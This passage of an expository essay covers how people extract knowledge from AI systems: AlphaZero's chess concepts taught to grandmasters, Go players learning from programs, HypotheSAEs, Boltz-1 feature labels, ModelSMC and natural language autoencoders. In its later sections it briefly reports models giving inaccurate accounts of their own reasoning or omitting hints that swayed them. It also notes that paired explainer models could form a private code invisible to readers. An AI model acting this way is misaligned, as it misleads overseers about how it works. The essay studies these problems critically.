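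In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They picture knowledge as two overlapping circles, $H$ for people and $M$ for machines. The overlap is shared knowledge, such as that a queen is worth more than a knight. They wanted the part of $M$ outside $H$, written $M - H$.

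*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* gives an example from the game of Go of knowledge that only a model had. In 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators. According to the paper, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it.

Earlier research on chess programs mostly explored concepts that the programs share with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to show that the network had many human concepts, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers of another strong chess network encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure dropped to between 50%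 and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may have discarded information the network no longer needed to choose a move.

A program can also play better than people just by calculating further ahead, without using any concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to find specific concepts and check that each was useful and new.

### Finding the idea behind a plan

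AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search uses these numbers to explore continuations, and it leaves a record of the lines it rejected as well as the one it chose.

If AlphaZero chose a line because it makes White's pieces more active, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one. The method looks for a vector $\mathbf{v}$, with one weight for each activation in a layer, that picks out such a pattern:

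$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ is the list after $t$ moves of the rejected line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights pushes most of them to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version must require a minimum difference between the two sides.

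Suppose that difference is 1 and the layer has three neurons. After one move, the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0), and after two moves by (2, −1, 1). The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives a difference of 1 both times, and its weights add up to 1. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also gives 1 both times, but its weights add up to only 0.5, so the method selects it, and the concept is whatever the first neuron responds to.

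AlphaZero's layers are much larger. The two that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 activations each, so many vectors could fit a single pair of lines by accident. To rule out more vectors, they added more rejected lines, some branching off after the first or second move. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Unlike the search for a formula, this search can proceed by small adjustments. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

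They applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. An idea that distinguishes them probably emerged late in training, when AlphaZero already played very well.

### Teaching another network first

Many of the resulting vectors were useless because they represented a single position or an idea players already knew. Grandmasters' time is scarce, so the researchers first tried to teach the concepts to a weaker network.

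For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the same inequalities. As the student, they used the latest version saved during AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

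Students improved more when trained on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played those positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, students taught a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to that concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

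The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one of the two layers, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games covered 8,269, about 5% more. In the other, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The researchers then measured how well they could rebuild each concept vector from $k$ directions of each kind:

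$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Each $\mathbf{u}_i$ is one of the directions, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are its weights in the best reconstruction. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 out of a thousand candidates would pass both tests.

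A high score shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but not that the idea is unknown to people. Grandmasters know many ideas that rarely appear in games because their opponents anticipate them. The researchers accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any new chess idea resembles an older one.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first looked for the best move in each puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Counting the repeats, each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles.

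| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version counts 15 puzzles but still reports that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which matches the older figure. With either count, the four players together went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half.

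One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. This takes two moves instead of one, but advancing the pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing in the same line.

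In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero played a quiet queen move to prepare for sacrificing a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves improving the placement of one's pieces and using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but that description also fits much other good chess. They admit that the two puzzles have no obvious common feature, so at least one grandmaster may have learned a concept that they extracted but can't define.

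Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts that the researchers tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The researchers mention several possible reasons why players did not improve on the other five, including harder puzzles in the final round, concepts that are difficult to teach, and overthinking.

### Did the teaching cause the improvement?

Eight rises against two falls is suggestive but not overwhelming. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises out of ten would still be about one in eighteen. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error that seems too small at 0.12. The changes are whole numbers that add up to eleven, and no set of eight rises, three ties and two falls with that total has a standard error below 0.32. The result would be very secure with the reported standard error,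 and even with 0.32 the gain would probably not be due to chance. However, the usual calculation treats the changes for the thirteen concepts as independent, and they came from only four people.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, which guards against deliberately putting easier puzzles last, but four puzzles per round are too few to balance difficulty reliably. The players had also just seen a dozen or more surprising answers, so they might have learned only to distrust the first natural move, and that alone could raise their scores. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already look for unusual moves routinely.

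A larger study could test the explanation by adding new puzzles based on concepts the player had never been taught. If the player improved equally on those, they had learned something general about the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers ran a similar comparison with the student networks, which learned less from random positions, but not with the grandmasters.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players' scores measure fidelity, with a grandmaster in place of the written rule. A player got no credit for a different move of equal strength, and would have got a point for copying a mistake by AlphaZero. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is usually a good guide to the best one. Still, chess makes this easier to check than it would be in most sciences, because researchers could have several strong programs play out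 both the player's move and AlphaZero's from each position.

### Playing better and knowing why

The final puzzles were new, so the players couldn't solve them by remembering AlphaZero's moves, but this doesn't establish that they understood the idea. The student networks also improved on positions they had not seen, through small changes to their parameters and without anyone explaining any move to them.

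*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a stricter standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt. By this standard, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who understands gases can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, without working out by how much.

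In the bishop puzzle, a player who understands the idea should see that the queen sacrifice depends on the advanced pawn. An examiner could test this by putting the pawn back on its original square and asking whether the sacrifice still works. A player who had only learned to favor sacrifices would give up the queen anyway. The test is much like an intervention on a network, except that the examiner changes the position and watches the player.

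The grandmasters' comments offer some evidence of this kind. One explained that the quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and put the queen on a better square for later. But AlphaZero had supplied the line, and strong players can often find reasons for a good move once they have seen it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article as saying that it is hard to tell how complete the players' understanding was.

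*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with a control group, in which people were also asked to put what they had learned into words. The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points on each move. Players who avoid losses earn at most about 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 to reach a region where each of the seven remaining moves earns 400, for a total of 2,650.

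People rarely discover this strategy. The researchers divided participants into groups, each with five "generations", and let later players watch recorded games by earlier ones. In the fifteen groups with only human players, one person out of 600 found the strategy. In another fifteen groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned it by trial and error in about five minutes.

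When the next generation chose whom to watch, 90% picked a program, usually because it had the highest score. In nine of the fifteen groups, people used the strategy in every later generation, after the programs were gone, but in the other six it died out. Players also wrote notes on how they approached the game, which later players never saw. In the mixed groups, 30% to 50% of each generation described accepting losses on purpose, while almost no one in the human-only groups did.

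The players who wrote this down had turned the model's behaviour into a rule, which is extraction in the full sense, and they applied it to networks they had never seen. But the rule fits in one sentence, and people had missed it mainly because they had only a few minutes and disliked losing points. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues also tried strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves, and people could neither learn them well nor pass them on. AlphaZero's concepts are probably between these two cases in difficulty.

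### What Go players learned

Go provides evidence from thousands of real games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand against AlphaGo Zero. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that computers had shown people to be "completely wrong", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

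Professional players began to study with such programs after a free one came out that year. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of players' decisions, which had been fairly stable, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Other things could have changed in 2017, so the most useful evidence comes from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers are closer to a control group than anything in the AlphaZero study. They may also have had less time to practise, but the comparison is still strong evidence that the programs caused much of the improvement.

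It is less clear whether the players understood the new moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program. dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train every day by reproducing the moves a program suggests, and that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the program's choices more than 37% of the time. Players could have memorized many of these moves, especially in the opening, where similar positions recur.

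*Computers and chess masters* also notes that players' moves became more novel, and that greater novelty went with better decisions. A move counts as novel if people have not played it before, so players might have copied these moves from a program or invented them after grasping new principles. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by looking at games in which the opponent leaves the familiar sequence. Memorisation no longer helps from that point, but a player who knows why the moves work should still be able to punish a bad reply.

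The distinction may not matter much to a professional who wants to win. It matters more to someone who hopes to use a model's knowledge elsewhere, because a memorised move is useful only in the positions it came from.

### Questions, answers and new words

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask about them. If a player wants to know why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3, a fixed set of examples may not contain the answer. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, so they can find out what is wrong with the alternatives.

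Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and a senior member of the AlphaZero study, has since taken this idea further. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Concepts in that zone are worth teaching, but learners won't understand concepts far beyond it. In 2025 she and several colleagues proposed that language models should teach through conversation. The model would track what a person already understands, choose its explanations accordingly, and be judged by how much the person learned.

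This could make teaching much more efficient than a fixed set of puzzles. It also gives the model more influence over what the person comes to believe, and a fluent tutor can leave students thinking they understand something they don't. Kim and her colleagues recognised that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. A chess player can at least check each of AlphaZero's replies on the board.

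Kim has also argued that people will need new words. Schut and colleagues make the same point about chess, where describing any new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one. For example, the description "exploiting weaknesses to improve piece placement" would not have helped anyone find the bishop move. In 2025 Kim, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos showed one way to create a word that a language model can use. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until including the word in a request had the desired effect, such as producing an answer of a certain length.

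That experiment gave a model a word for something people already understood. Learning a word for one of the model's own concepts would be harder, because people would have to work out its meaning from examples. Chess players often learn words this way. Beginners learn what a "fork" is by seeing one piece attack two others in several positions, and the name lets them recall the idea, discuss it and look for it. Grandmasters would still need the puzzles to learn AlphaZero's bishop idea, but a word for it would let them argue about whether a new position is another example. If they couldn't agree, that would suggest they had not all learned the same thing.

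### Solutions that people may never follow

People may be unable to learn some of what models know, even with good teaching. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has been very useful to biologists but has not yet given them a new intuition for how proteins fold. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes the physicist Isaac Tamblyn, who had seen AI produce results that were not obvious beforehand but was unsure whether he had gained any general understanding from them.

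Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has developed programs that design quantum-optics experiments no one had thought of, and laboratories have built many of them. Krenn and Champion write that it usually takes weeks to understand how a computer-designed experiment works. According to Newsroom America, Krenn expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand at all, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He considers this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, raised a similar concern about mathematics, declaring in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

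Krenn and Champion argue that if a machine answers a question people could not, its solution "must contain new ideas and tricks". Chess gives a reason to doubt this. Computers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from checkmate, and one of the forced wins takes more than 500 moves. A person can verify such a win with a computer's help, but there may be no idea in it beyond the fact that each move works. In contrast, the reason for AlphaZero's bishop move can be explained in a few sentences.

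Krenn's remedy is to build tools, possibly using AI themselves, that break a difficult solution into pieces small enough to understand. He and his colleagues had already built one for their own field, Theseus, in 2021. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and keeps removing lines that the experiment doesn't need. The remaining graph is often simple enough for a physicist to see at once why the experiment works.

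The physicists tested this understanding roughly as de Regt's criterion suggests. Theseus found a way to produce a certain kind of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, for systems with two possible states. The physicists recognised the structure that made it work and extended it to systems with more states. They could not have copied this extension from Theseus, because it had not produced a solution for those systems.

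Theseus had an advantage over the AlphaZero project because physicists chose a readable form before the search began, much as Christiano wanted for his background text. They could do this because a drawing with a few lines can capture everything that matters in many quantum-optics experiments. No one has a comparable notation for what AlphaZero detects in a chess position, so Schut and colleagues had to rely on grandmasters to work it out from puzzles.

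## Can language models write the explanation?

The AlphaZero study relied on world champions to look for the idea behind a set of puzzles, and no one could say exactly what the idea was. A language model can compare twenty examples and propose a sentence about them for a few cents. Researchers now use language models to write hypotheses about datasets, labels for features, scientific simulators, and descriptions of a network's activations. These models easily produce plausible text, so the value of each method depends on how well it can detect when that text is wrong.

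### From clicks to hypotheses

The website Upworthy used to write several headlines for the same article and show each reader one at random. An archive of these tests records which headlines attracted more clicks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses the archive to test HypotheSAEs, a method that takes texts with known outcomes and writes sentences about what predicts those outcomes.

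An existing model first turns each headline into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a few features, as in the dog network. The autoencoder needs only about a thousand features because it has to describe headlines rather than all of language. A regression then picks out the features that predict clicks. For numerical outcomes it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - F\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

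Here $y$ lists the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $F$ holds the strength of every feature in every text, and $\beta$ gives each feature a weight. The program adjusts $\lambda$ until exactly 20 features have nonzero weights. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as which headline won, need a logistic version of the formula.

For each of the 20 features, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then proposes three concepts, each meant to be present in the first group and absent from the second. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads 200 texts and marks which ones contain each concept. The method keeps the concept that best separates the texts with strong activation from those with weak activation.

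Movva and colleagues proved why this check on the label matters. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts with a property and texts without it. Then

$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{feature}}| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(P(\text{label absent}),\ P(\text{feature inactive}))}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose $S_{\text{feature}}$ is 0.30, precision is 90%, recall is 85%, and the label and the feature each occur in 5% of texts. The right-hand side is $0.15/0.95 \approx 0.16$, so $S_{\text{label}}$ must be at least 0.14. If recall drops to 60%, the right-hand side rises to 0.42, which is more than $S_{\text{feature}}$, so the label might predict nothing.

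The final test uses texts that played no part in the earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini marks each one for all 20 concepts, and a second regression shows which concepts still predict the outcome after allowing for the other 19. With 20 chances to succeed by luck, a concept has to reach a significance level of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. Fifteen of the 20 headline hypotheses passed, including these:

| What the headline does | Difference in chance of winning | AUROC by itself |
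|---|---|---|
| Mentions photographs or images | +0.26 | 0.51 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | 0.56 |
| Asks the reader a question | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| Mentions efforts that help a community | −0.16 | 0.53 |

Mentioning images has the largest effect but an AUROC barely above guessing, presumably because few headlines mention them. All 20 hypotheses together reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for three rival methods. Across the headlines, restaurant reviews and US Congress speeches, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, versus 24 for the best rival method.

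One rival method predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its strongest hypothesis, that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", more or less restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found mentions of food poisoning and aggressive staff, which are problems a restaurant owner could address.

Some of the sentences also improved on earlier research. A well-known study of Congress counted phrases and found that "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but it didn't show what Democrats said about the companies. HypotheSAEs produced the hypothesis that the speaker criticises oil companies. Of its 33 significant hypotheses about the speeches, 28 still helped predict a speaker's party after controlling for the 300 phrases in the earlier study.

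The method is cheap because the language model reads only enough texts to write and check a few labels. Processing 114,000 speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. A competing method that had a language model annotate 20,000 of the speeches took 15 hours and cost $70.

The final test compares the sentence with what readers clicked on, so it doesn't matter much whether the sentence faithfully describes the original 1,536 numbers. But the method relies on GPT-4o-mini to decide which headlines "mention surprise", both to choose the sentence and to test it. If the model also marks headlines that merely withhold information, Movva and colleagues have found a real pattern but misnamed it. Having people mark a few hundred headlines would reveal this. An earlier study of the same archive used human annotators to validate its five hypotheses.

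Even a correctly named property may predict clicks only because it often appears with something else, such as a video. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can allow for such factors when selecting features, but only if they think of the factors and name them in advance.

### Testing a label for a feature

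Researchers test a label for a feature inside a model against the feature's own activations, because there is no separate outcome, such as clicks, to predict. One language model writes the label. A second model, which sees only the label and some new inputs, predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each input. Given the label "snow", it should predict high activation for a ski slope and low activation for a beach. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

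A low score may mean that the label is poor or that the feature doesn't stand for any single concept. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tests these possibilities separately, using features from the middle of the main network of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

The first test needs no label. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is given five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long. Four come from places where the feature is active, and the fifth is an intruder. If the four have something in common, the judge should be able to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a feature passed if the judge was right at least 50% of the time. Of 141 features, 17 passed.

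The judge used a simpler method than the researchers intended, picking the stretch whose highlighted amino acids differed from the others. It showed no sign of recognising what that part of the protein does. Over all 5,640 trials it was right 34.3% of the time, while a rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time. Sixteen of the 17 successful features also passed under this rule. In trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other stretches, the judge's accuracy was 15.3%, no better than guessing.

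Even the length limit on the judge's answers affected its score. On features known to detect a particular amino acid, it scored 17% with a limit of 16 tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. Without those known cases, the researchers could easily have concluded that the features were meaningless.

The second test checked the label, a one-sentence description of each feature that the same language model wrote in response to a separate request. The researchers worked out by hand what each description implied about a public database of proteins. For example, "zinc-binding histidines" implies that the feature should respond to histidine, an amino acid, and especially to histidines that bind zinc. Histidine often binds zinc, so any histidine detector would look like a zinc detector when compared with all amino acids. The researchers therefore checked the second implication by comparing histidines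 only with other histidines.

All 17 claims about amino acids held up, which is unsurprising because the describer had seen the highlighted letters. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held up. One of the best labels described a feature that responds to the histidine in a three-letter pattern found in kinases, a large family of enzymes. The feature was active on nine of the 23 instances of the pattern in the data, and it was active 114 times as often there as on histidines generally. Another feature had an accurate zinc label but scored only 42% in the intruder test, so using that test as a filter would have discarded it.

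Both tests check what a feature responds to, but neither shows that Boltz-1 uses the feature to predict a protein's shape. Showing that would require an intervention.

### Programs that scientists can read

Scientists often put their understanding of a system into a simulator, a program whose equations represent the system's parts and how they interact. Symbolic regression struggles to find anything as long as a simulator. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the program instead. Their system, ModelSMC, handles simulators with hundreds of lines of code.

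ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate programs. In each round it copies the promising ones, drops the weak ones, and asks a language model to revise some of the rest, using their recent history and comments on how they performed. It then weights each program $m$ by how probable the program makes the real observations $x$:

$$p(x \mid m) = \int p(x \mid m, \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The numbers $\theta$ are the program's adjustable settings, and the integral averages over all their plausible values. This penalises programs that fit only when finely tuned. Suppose one program gives the observations a probability of 0.9, but only for 1% of settings, and another gives them 0.2 for 30% of settings. If both give practically zero elsewhere, the first scores 0.009 and the second 0.06. Calculating the average exactly is usually impossible, so ModelSMC runs each program with many random settings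 and uses another trained model to estimate the probability.

In one test, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced the part for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to fill in the missing part using measurements taken at five times on each of four diets. In every run, it gave most of the weight to a narrow family of mechanisms very similar to the original.

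A second test started from ten recordings of real neurons and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard account of how neurons fire. ModelSMC could add more ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of the cell. Programs with a slow potassium channel, the M-type, ranked first in nine of ten runs. Several candidates for a second channel fitted about equally well, so it wasn't possible to tell from the recordings which was right.

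These programs describe kidneys and neurons directly, so no one has to interpret a predictive network first. But both tests recovered mechanisms already in the scientific literature, which the language model may have reproduced from its training data. Wahl and colleagues leave open whether their method will find new mechanisms, and stress that it can't find a structure the language model never proposes.

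ModelSMC also didn't fit the data better than simpler methods. A version that kept only one candidate at a time had a better median fit on all three problems, though the researchers describe the methods as performing about equally well. Keeping a population of candidates has the advantage of showing which rival explanations survive. The researchers also used a language model to sort 1,445 programs from the neuron test into 11 types before comparing their weights.

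Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl of the ModelSMC team, presents a three-step research program of constraining, building and interpreting scientific models. ModelSMC is an early version of the building step. The remaining work includes finding ways to evaluate candidates with less computation, likelihood estimates that account for their own errors, and a measure of how similar two programs are. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), by other researchers, describes a separate system that also uses data to weigh simulators written by a language model.

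### Turning activations into sentences

A feature label describes what many inputs have in common. Researchers also want to know what a model's activations represent while it processes one particular input. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduced a way to put this into words. One language model turns a list of activations into a text description, and another reconstructs the activations from that text alone. The pair scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original.

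This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. The developers trained the pair with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out descriptions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reconstruction improved during training, and Anthropic reports that the descriptions also became more informative, even though the score did not directly reward this.

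In the dog network, the husky's activations were (3.6, 4.8, 2), where the last number came from snow. If the description is "a wolf-like dog", the second model might reconstruct (3.6, 4.8, 0), which has a squared error of 4. "A wolf-like dog on snow" could remove the error and so improve the score. But so could "a wolf-like dog in Norway in February", if the second model has learned that such words usually go with snow. The invented details would then improve the reconstruction, even though the network never recorded a country or a month.

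Because the two models train together, they could even develop a private code. For example, "Norway" might come to mean snow in every description, including those of photographs taken in Canada. To test for this, someone could paraphrase the descriptions and check whether the reconstructions get worse. If they get much worse, that would suggest the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

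Judging the descriptions by common sense also has limits. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the study does not call it false, because a model might conceivably represent something about dogs while reading a recipe.

Accuracy is easier to measure when researchers have planted the answer. In late 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they called activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles could recover facts that the researchers had trained into a model, even when the model's input text didn't mention them. This shows that the method can work, but the oracles may still give made-up answers about things no one planted.

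### Asking the model itself

The simplest approach is to ask a model how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers checked such an explanation in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and the model had learned to describe it from what people write about addition rather than from how it adds.

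Models also leave out influences on their answers. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

Self-explanation works better in some settings. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as between apartments or between loans, according to randomly generated weights. An apartment's natural light might count for twice as much as its quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only choices, but the models could afterwards report the weights fairly accurately. Training them to report such weights made their reports more accurate, including about choices the researchers had not trained them to make.

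For the bank, this would mean asking the lending model how much it relies on postcodes. Plunkett and colleagues could check the answers because they had set the weights themselves, but the bank would have to change postcodes on real applications to check its model's answer. After that test, the answer would add little, except perhaps by suggesting what else to change.

### Who judges what is plausible?

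Christiano's search lacked a good way to propose texts, and language models now provide one for short texts. For about a dollar, HypotheSAEs writes sentences that pass a test on new data, and ModelSMC repeatedly revises whole programs. No one has shown that such a search can produce the enormous $Z$ that Christiano later expected to need.

He also wanted people to judge how plausible a text was and what it implied about each case. HypotheSAEs uses GPT-4o-mini instead of people to work out what a text implies, and ModelSMC does this by running a program. HypotheSAEs doesn't measure plausibility and keeps whatever predicts well. ModelSMC has a prior, but it is the probability that the language model would write a given program.

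This matters when the data don't favor one explanation. Suppose two ion channels explain the neuron recordings equally well, but the language model proposes the first ten times as often. The first will end up with about ten times the total weight. How often a language model proposes an explanation is a reasonable guide to how plausible scientists find it, since the model learned partly from scientific writing. But where the literature is wrong, that frequency is misleading, and a second language model asked to check the result would probably make the same mistake.

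When the winning explanation is a sentence about headlines, or even a few hundred lines of code, an expert can read it and object. If $Z$ is billions of words long, people could judge only a small sample of its passages, and a model that imitates their judgments would have to judge the rest. This again ensures good quality on average but doesn't protect against rare, serious errors.

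## How much of the computation does a short explanation leave out?

Christiano's search scores a text's plausibility once and its predictions on every example. With a billion examples, even a tiny improvement in prediction on each one justifies adding a lot of text.

Suppose a detail improves the prediction of each example by a millionth of a nat on average, far too little for anyone to notice. Over a billion examples, the improvement adds up to 1,000 nats. Suppose also that each added word makes the text about 1,100 times less probable, a loss of 7 nats. The gain would then offset the loss from about 140 added words. Both assumed figures are illustrative. A dull sentence that everyone believes would lose much less than 7 nats per word, so the text could grow even longer.

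A sentence about a rare case can be worth including in the same way. At 7 nats a word, a 20-word sentence takes 140 nats. A breed of dog that appears in one photograph in a million appears in 1,000 of a billion photographs. A 20-word sentence about that breed makes up for its length if it adds 0.14 nats on each of those photographs, which means raising the probability of the right answer by about 15%.

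In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the original detail would gain a thousandth of a nat, too little to justify adding a single word. Over the 15.1 trillion tokens that trained the largest K2-Horizon model, it would gain enough to justify more than two million words. The best-scoring text therefore gets longer as the data grow, as long as there are more details to find. This fits Christiano's later guess that $Z$ would be about as large as the network. A short explanation has to leave out some of these details.

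### What high fidelity can hide

An explanation that agrees with a model on 99.9% of a billion cases disagrees with it on a million, and the percentage doesn't show which million. Suppose a network screens card payments for fraud and flags one in a thousand. The rule "no payment is fraudulent" has a fidelity of 99.9%, yet it misses every payment the network flagged.

A more sensible rule can have a milder version of this problem. If all one million disagreements fall within a group of two million people, the rule is wrong about how the model treats half of that group. An analyst who compares the rule and the model on 10,000 random cases would see about ten disagreements, and might not notice what those people have in common.

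Fidelity also can't separate two explanations that always give the same answer. Here are two ways to find the larger of two numbers:

> If $a$ is greater than $b$, output $a$. Otherwise output $b$.
> Output $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b + |a-b|)$.

A network that outputs the larger of two numbers could be explained as computing $(a+b+|a-b|)/2$, or as comparing the numbers and copying the larger. Both explanations give the right answer for every pair, so both have perfect fidelity to any network that does this task correctly, although they describe different computations. The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition posed the same problem. If a fault inside the network shrank $|a-b|$ by a tenth, a network that used the formula would answer 9.9 for 10 and 8, while one that compared them and copied the larger would still answer 10.

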